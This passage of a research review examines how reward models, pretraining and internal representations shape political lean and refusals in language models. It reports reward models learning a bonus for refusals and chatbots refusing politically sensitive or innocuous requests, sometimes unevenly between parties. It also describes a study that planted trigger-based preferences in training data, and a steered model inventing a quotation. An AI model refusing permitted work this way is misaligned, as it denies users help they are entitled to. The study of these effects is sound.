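Christian and colleagues then tested 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", are about achieving one's own goals. Communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", are about forming and keeping ties with others. Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the rankings reflect something like values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly.

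The ten models didn't all have the same training data, so differences in data could have contributed. The researchers therefore checked the probabilities that the underlying language models, Gemma and Llama, assigned to these words before any tuning, and found the same contrast. They also trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings, and the difference appeared again.

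More preference data reduced the difference between the two reward models. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With about 100,000, it largely closed. But reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from another team kept a striking gap after more than 630,000, possibly because that team's training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

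None of these tests compared left-wing answers with right-wing ones, and agency and communion don't correspond to political parties. Both the American left and right use "freedom" as a slogan, for example. Christian and colleagues also tested words for five moral concerns that psychologists have linked to political views, but the results don't line up with a party. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models gave higher ranks to fairness, which liberals tend to stress, and to authority, which conservatives tend to stress. The Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to care, a more liberal concern, and to loyalty and sanctity, which are more conservative.

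The study makes one explanation of the truth-only result more plausible. If reward models inherit values from pretraining, they could also inherit a political lean that training on truth then failed to remove. Christian and colleagues have released their matched reward models, so anyone could use them to score the left-leaning and right-leaning statements. If the lean changed with the base model while the preference data stayed the same, pretraining would be at least part of the cause.

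Inheritance would also complicate the claim that a reward model is the source of a political pattern, because the reward model would be amplifying a lean that began in the base model. That lean would enter the formula twice, through the base probability and through the reward. Suppose the base model favours a left-leaning answer by 1.5 to 1, and the reward model has inherited a preference of 0.2 points for it. At β = 0.2, the chatbot would favour that answer by about 4 to 1. Adjusting β couldn't remove the lean, because a high value would keep the chatbot close to the base model, a low value would give more weight to the reward model, and both models have the lean.

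### Whose survey answers score highest

Researchers can also look for politics in a reward model by checking whose opinions it resembles. Elle (2025) did this for seven public reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives*, using 493 of the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected. Each model scored every possible answer to each question. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how closely they matched the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

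The models best matched Southerners with less formal education. People who identified with neither main party and those with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well, while people with strong ideologies and members of certain religious groups ranked worse. The seven models differed a lot in how well they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups in much the same order. For political parties, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.83.

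This looks like the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models, whose opinions had moved towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. It is also somewhat at odds with Fulay and colleagues' result, since UltraRM, a reward model also used in their study, gave higher scores to left-leaning statements there.

The conversion to percentages may explain much of the conflict. Suppose a reward model scores four answers at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. The percentages then all fall between 22 and 28, although the second answer clearly scores highest. Percentages this even will be closer to those of a group whose members disagree with one another than to those of committed liberals or committed conservatives, whichever answer scored highest. If the scores were often this close, we would expect the poor match with strong ideologies on both sides. Researchers could measure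 how much of the ranking comes from this effect by putting a fake reward model that gives every answer the same score through the same procedure.

Reinforcement learning trains a chatbot on differences between scores, and with a small β it could turn that 0.1-point advantage into a strong preference. Fulay and colleagues' comparison of average scores is therefore better for detecting a lean, while Elle's comparison is more useful for showing that a reward model's scores can resemble some groups' opinions more than others'.

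Elle also tried telling the reward models who was answering, for example by stating the person's party. This had almost no effect on their scores, and in most cases it made the match with the named group slightly worse. Chatbots respond strongly to similar information about a user. If public reward models are typical, a chatbot's habit of adapting to the user's politics may come from something other than the reward model. The evidence is weak, however, because the prompts asked the models to score a group member's survey answer rather than a chatbot's reply to that person.

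Elle also tested refusals with questions designed to expose stereotypes, such as which of two men, a Christian and a Muslim, probably planted a bomb when the text doesn't say. One option is that the answer is unknown, which Elle counts as a refusal. One reward model never gave this option the highest score, while another did the opposite. Public reward models thus differ greatly in how they score declining to answer, so a finding about refusals in one may not apply to another.

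### A learned bonus for refusing

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study of how a reward model comes to favour refusals. It compares two versions of a reward model from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, from before and after training on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons. The later version is also one of the three public models that Fulay and colleagues tested.

Anthropic's raters chose replies for being helpful and harmless. The researchers wanted to know what else the reward model had learned from those choices. They had GPT-4 label every reply for 19 features, including refusal, eloquence and positive tone. They then estimated how many points each feature added to a reply's score when the others stayed the same.

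| Feature of the reply | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Helpful | +0.79 | +1.08 |
| Eloquent | +1.40 | +0.81 |
| Positive tone | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | +0.61 |

Anthropic's data was meant to teach most of this. The reward model's bonus for refusals is more surprising, because refusals made up 4.8 per cent of both the replies that raters chose and the replies they rejected. Raters may have chosen refusals of dangerous requests and rejected refusals of innocent ones, and the reward model may have learned the first preference better than the second.

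Whether a refusal outscores a helpful reply depends largely on whether the reward model treats the reply as harmful. A helpful, harmless reply gets 3.17 points from these features, about half a point more than the 2.70 for a harmless refusal that helps nobody. If the helpful reply counts as harmful, it gets only 1.08, which is 1.62 less than the refusal. With β = 1 and two equally likely replies, the chatbot would choose the helpful one by about 1.6 to 1 in the first case and the refusal by about 5 to 1 in the second. These figures come from adding up the points for each feature, and real scores don't add up this neatly.

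This could fill a gap in Semafor's explanation of the Trump poem, which didn't account for why a habit of avoiding insults would stop a chatbot from writing praise. If Trump's name alone lowered the poem's harmlessness score, because the name appears in so much hostile text, a refusal could score higher than the poem. A poem about Biden wouldn't lose those points, so the chatbot would write it. Revel and colleagues didn't test politicians or parties, so this remains a guess. Researchers could easily check it on the OpenAssistant model by scoring a poem and a refusal for each politician in several hundred matched pairs, then seeing whether the difference between the two scores depends on the party.

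*SEAL* offers a way to test whether a reward model has departed from its raters' preferences. In 26 per cent of the comparisons, the reward model still scored the reply that raters had rejected higher after training. Much of this is probably noise in the ratings. GPT-4 rated the two replies as equally helpful and harmless in 73 per cent of all the pairs, and where the reward model had disagreed with the raters both before and after training, GPT-4 agreed with the raters only 34 per cent of the time. But if the reward model consistently favoured refusal in the disagreements involving one party's politicians, while the raters had treated the parties alike, that would be the evidence needed to identify the reward model as the source of the political difference.

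The bonus for a positive tone may explain some of Fulay and colleagues' results. In the clean-energy pair, the left-leaning statement promises jobs and the right-leaning one complains about waste. If many pairs differ in this way, a reward model that favours a positive tone will appear to favour the left. Taxation would be an exception, since a conservative can promise lower taxes. The tone labels are not very reliable, however. When Revel and colleagues had other models label a sample of the replies, those models agreed with GPT-4 fairly well on harmlessness but sometimes not at all on tone and eloquence.

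### From a tilted reward to an uneven refusal

These studies show that some reward models score one political side higher, that reward models can carry over values from a base model, and that at least one learned to favour refusals. None of the studies trained a chatbot with these reward models to test the effect. No published study seems to have traced a political tilt from a reward model to a chatbot and then to the chatbot's refusals.

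That step is necessary because the formula gives the exact effect of a reward on an answer's probability only for the ideal result of training, and actual training stops well before that. The chatbot can also learn only from answers it produces, so if it never writes a refusal to a certain kind of request, the reward model never scores one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same link between reward and probability to trace how a systematic shift in raters' judgements could pass through a reward model into a chatbot, but notes that the size of the effect in real systems "remains to be measured".

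Where researchers have measured the effect, the chatbot showed only part of the reward model's bias. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted a preference in the comparisons, so that the reward model favoured a particular kind of answer whenever a document contained a trigger. The reward models' bias was 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, while the chatbots trained with them had a bias of only about 0.08 and 0.12, roughly a fifth as large. The preference had nothing to do with politics, and a weaker penalty might have passed more of the bias on to the chatbots. But the result fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that PPO barely changed a model's political stances even when the comparisons always favoured one side. A reward can also have a larger effect than anyone expected, as the goblins in OpenAI's models showed.

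*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) comes nearest to the political question. Its researchers built rewards with an adjustable political lean, used them to select answers, and trained chatbots on the selected answers. They also trained ordinary reward models on deliberately biased comparisons, to examine whether the bias passes into chatbots trained on those models' selections. Meta used a reward model in a similar way for Llama 3, so the study is relevant to real products. But the researchers set the political lean themselves, so the study can't show that one would arise from non-political feedback. Their selection procedure also applied the lean only to political prompts. For harmful requests, where the candidate answers included refusals, it chose without political steering.

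*BiasReducer* (2026) used a suitable design to study other kinds of bias, namely needless length, unsupported confidence and sycophancy. It trained the same chatbot twice, once with a reward model's original scoring layer and once with a version edited to make it less biased. The starting point, prompts, penalty and training schedule were identical, so any consistent difference between the chatbots had to come from the scores.

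To apply the design to refusals, researchers could train a reward model on comparisons that contain no politics, then use matched pairs to check whether it favours refusing requests about one party's politicians. They would then train two chatbots, one with that reward model and one with a version edited to treat the parties alike, and measure the gap in refusal rates between the parties in both chatbots and in the model they started from. A gap that appeared only with the unedited version would show that the reward model caused it. If both chatbots had the same gap, the reward model's tilt would not be the cause, and the first thing to check would be whether the starting model already had the gap.

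## Measurements inside the model

Many explanations for why a political pattern spreads, such as the idea that one trait brings others with it, are claims about what happens inside a model. The experiments described so far measured only answers and scores. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers outside AI companies therefore need an open model, and most often use the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

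### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and after each one it holds 4,096 numbers for every token it has read. These numbers are the model's hidden state, which the later layers use to choose the next word. Most of the numbers have no obvious meaning on their own.

Researchers use a linear probe to look for a concept in the hidden state. They collect hidden states for two kinds of text, such as Republican and Democratic tweets, and assign a weight to each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score. The researchers adjust the weights until Republican tweets tend to score high and Democratic tweets low. If a hidden state had only three numbers, (2, 1, 4), and the weights were (0.5, −1, 0.25), the score would be 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The weights also define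 the direction in which moving a hidden state raises its score fastest.

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model writes, then check whether the text changes.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few features in a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction, and the rebuilt state is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is, plus a constant vector. *LangFIR* (2026) describes these features as much easier to interpret than a model's individual neurons. Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it most. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) cautions that such a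 name may describe when the feature is active but not what it causes.

### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. In the earliest layers, the probes did little better than chance. At layer 18, the probe gave a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one about 94 per cent of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64 per cent of the time. Tam concludes that the model encodes more partisan information than its answers show. But the two percentages measure different things, and the probe was trained on labelled tweets, so the gap doesn't show that the model can use all of that information.

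*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) found similar structure in three open models. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for separate directions for several dimensions of political opinion instead of a single left–right one.

Tam then steered the tuned model on 150 prompts about contested issues. When steered left, it completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for comprehensive coverage. When steered right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed those words to a real Republican congressman, apparently inventing the quotation. Steering also changed the answers to some questions that weren't openly political. Asked where in the US to move, the model recommended cities such as Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and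 Omaha when steered right. Steering did not give its car-buying advice a partisan slant.

The direction didn't control all of the model's political stances. The model's answers opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed the model along the direction. When Tam removed the direction from the hidden state, answers to some prompts still took a side, with one calling Medicare for All a step back for patient care, so other parts of the model must also carry political content.

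### The same direction before and after tuning

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam used this direction to compare the tuned model with its base model on 84 unfinished sentences about political issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The base model's partisan scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253, a range of 1.753. The tuned model's ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range of about 0.40.

This drop is more than fourfold, but much of it comes from one prompt, "The Heritage Foundation promotes", which gave the base model its highest score, nearly five standard deviations above the model's average. The standard deviation, which depends less on any single prompt, also fell more than threefold, from 0.235 to 0.07.

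Tuning also changed the text the model wrote. The base model continued the Heritage Foundation prompt in the voice of that conservative think tank, and wrote as "we" when the prompt was about the American Civil Liberties Union. The tuned model described both organisations from the outside. Tam reports that the tuned model wrote balanced text on every political prompt, and suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forcing models to choose an answer.

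To see what made up the partisan scores, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder on the tweets, with 32,768 features of which 64 could be active at once. For each of the most partisan features, Tam read the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly. Five features had recognisable political content, three of them Republican (attacks on Biden, general opposition, and crime and inflation) and two Democratic (progressive legislation and social justice). These five were occasionally active on the 84 prompts in the base model, but were exactly zero on every prompt in the tuned model.

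In the base model, the social justice feature was active on prompts about abortion, the ACLU and Planned Parenthood, but also on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. If one feature serves both politics and everyday advice, training that changes the feature for one could affect the other. Pretraining would then have created a simple route for political generalisation. But the label may be too narrow, and the feature could respond to something else these prompts share, such as being about what people need. Tam didn't steer the model along this feature, so there is no evidence that doing so would have changed the breakfast advice.

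The tuned model's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side, even though its text was neutral. The autoencoder's constant accounted for 0.114 of this, the active features for 0.041 and reconstruction error for the rest. Tam attributes the constant to the collection of tweets. Most of the active features' contribution came from one feature for formal writing with numbered points and cited sources. Of the 20 tweets Tam examined for this feature, 18 were Republican, so a formal style scores as slightly Republican whatever the content.

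The tweets can't fully explain the constant of 0.114. The average Republican tweet scored only 0.080 and the average Democratic one −0.086, so the average over all the tweets must be below 0.114. But these figures support Tam's broader point that the offset isn't a political lean. Taken literally, they would make the tuned model's response to a typical prompt, even one about cooking, more Republican than a typical Republican's tweet, so the scale evidently doesn't mean the same thing for prompts as it does for tweets.

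### Did tuning disconnect the model's politics?

Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but stopped it from affecting the model's output. The main evidence is a steering test on 12 prompts, in which Tam pushed the base and tuned models along two political features, three style features and the full partisan direction. A strong push along the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described what the programmes were designed to do. Pushing along the progressive feature made the base model advocate for the programmes but only slightly changed the tuned model's framing.

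Tam also points out that steering moved the partisan scores equally in both versions, and takes this as a sign that tuning left the internal representation responsive. But adding a fixed direction to any hidden state changes its score by a fixed amount, so the scores would move equally in any two models.

Steering along the full direction did change the tuned model's text in Tam's earlier study, so tuning can't have completely severed the connection. The tuned model may resist only pushes along single features, which are much weaker. On Tam's scale, the strongest push along the anti-Biden feature raised the score by 1.46, compared with 12 for the full direction. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), a broader change to Llama 3.1 8B reliably shifted its answers on a political test. It adjusted a quarter of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information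 between words. Tam accepts that such interventions can reactivate partisan output, which fits a weakened connection better than a severed one.

The prompt format may also explain part of the contrast. In the earlier study, the tuned model finished Tam's sentences much as a base model would. In the later one, it restated the prompt and replied like an assistant, which suggests that Tam used the chat format only the second time. Every prompt in that format ends with the same markers, so if Tam again read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, those states would be more alike in every respect, not just politically.

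The number of different features active across the 84 prompts fell from 706 in the base model to 244 in the tuned one, so the narrowing went well beyond politics. The five political features could still activate in the tuned model, because Tam first found them in its response to tweets. Researchers could find out whether tuning did anything specific to partisanship by giving both versions the same plain text and checking how much the scores narrowed along unrelated directions.

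The probe is another weakness, because Tam trained it only on the tuned model and warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan without a separate probe. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, show that a probe can transfer badly even within one model. They used uncontroversial facts to train probes to recognise true statements. When they told the model to respond as a liberal or a conservative, the probes gave politically slanted readings on controversial claims. Still, the base model's text tended to match its scores in Tam's examples, so the probe's direction probably captured something political in the base model too.

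All of this concerns one small model whose preference training used DPO. Tam notes that a model tuned with PPO might behave differently.

### Erasing politics and counting refusals

Tam's comparison was about stance. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals in the same tuned Llama model and in OLMo 7B. It used 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half were based on tweets that X had removed or withheld, and half on questions that are sensitive in China, adapted to other countries.

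They then used concept erasure, which edits the hidden state so that a linear probe can no longer distinguish political prompts from others. To find what to erase, they compared 150 political prompts with 150 about non-political taboos. A probe told the two sets apart perfectly before the edit but did no better than guessing afterwards.

Erasing politics reduced Llama's refusal rate from 63 to 15 per cent and OLMo's from 21 to 9 per cent. Llama therefore seems to refuse many of these requests partly because they look political. If so, political content still strongly influenced the tuned model's behaviour, even if it rarely made the model take a side.

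However, if the two sets of 150 prompts differed in anything besides politics, the edit would have removed that too. It may also have damaged the model. The refusal rate leaves out nonsensical replies, and Yadav and colleagues don't report how many there were after erasure. Erasing an unrelated concept in the same way would show how much of the drop in refusals comes from the editing itself.

The result can't explain why a chatbot refuses requests about one politician and grants them about another, because the erased concept was politics in general, not a party. But it suggests how refusals could spread between political topics. If raters reward refusals on a few political topics, training could strengthen a link between a request looking political and the chatbot refusing it, and that link would also apply to topics that nobody rated.

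### Neurons shared between topics

Zhang and colleagues found that training a model on one topic also changed its stance on five others, and they looked for the neurons responsible. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation varies with the text. For each of the six topics, the researchers trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of a model, ran both on the same text and selected the 5 per cent of neurons whose activations differed most. Most of the selected neurons, about 4.35 per cent of all neurons, were the same for all six topics, and the researchers called these "general political neurons". Only about 0.65 per cent of all neurons were specific to a topic.

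The overlap is far too large to be chance, but some of it may not be political. The selection didn't adjust for how much each neuron's activation normally varies, so neurons that vary a lot on any text could have been selected every time. Comparing copies of the model trained on two kinds of non-political data would show how many of the same neurons are selected even without political data.

Further tests give better evidence that these neurons affect the model's answers. When the researchers copied the general neurons' activations from a right-leaning model into the original while it wrote its answers, the answers generally moved right across topics. Copying the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly affected answers on the topic in question.

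In the other test, they trained the models on right-leaning answers about one topic while keeping the general neurons fixed. They measured the spread as the typical change in stance on the other five topics, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). For Llama 3.1 8B, the average spread was 0.63 with ordinary training and 0.42 with the general neurons fixed. Fixing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce the spread.

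Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 20 per cent reduction, which matches the drop of about 0.2 points on their scale. As a share of the original spread, the reduction was about a third for this model and up to two-fifths for the others, so most of the spread remained.

When the researchers held many more neurons fixed, selecting from the top 25 per cent instead of the top 5, the spread from training on crime rose from 0.43 to 0.70, close to the 0.85 of ordinary training. The larger selection would have included the smaller one, so the extra spread must have come through neurons that were still free to change. The general neurons seem to be an easy route between topics but not the only one. The measure of stance was crude, because the researchers prompted the model for "a leaning perspective" without specifying a direction, and the judge could only answer left or right.

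### Associations that change with a persona

Kozlowski and colleagues measured how a model's associations change when it takes on a political character. They told eight tuned models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, then recorded where about 9,500 common words fell on scales such as liberal–conservative, good–bad and soft–hard. They built each scale from the hidden states for pairs of opposite words.

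In Llama 3.1 8B with no instructions, a word's position on the liberal–conservative scale was unrelated to its position on the good–bad scale (correlation 0.02). When the model responded as a liberal, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75). When it responded as a conservative, the relationship reversed and was just as strong. Less obviously political associations changed too. For example, "hard" was more closely associated with "strong" and "good" for the conservative persona than for the liberal one. The changes were similar across the eight models (average correlation 0.84).

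This supports the idea that a political pattern can spread through a persona. If adopting one character changes many associations at once, training on one topic can shift the model's stances on others just by making that character more likely.

The same measurements give less support to the theory that a helpful assistant takes on the politics of nice, helpful people. When the researchers told Llama to respond as a helpful AI assistant, the correlation between the political scale and the good–bad scale was only 0.21. The instruction to be helpful didn't seem to make the model strongly associate either political side with good, though it may have political associations that these two scales miss.

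These personas came from a prompt, and fine-tuning on narrow data may work differently. Researchers could test this by training a Gemma 3 model on the slanted economics answers and measuring its word associations before and after, to see whether they change as they do when a prompt tells the model to be a conservative.
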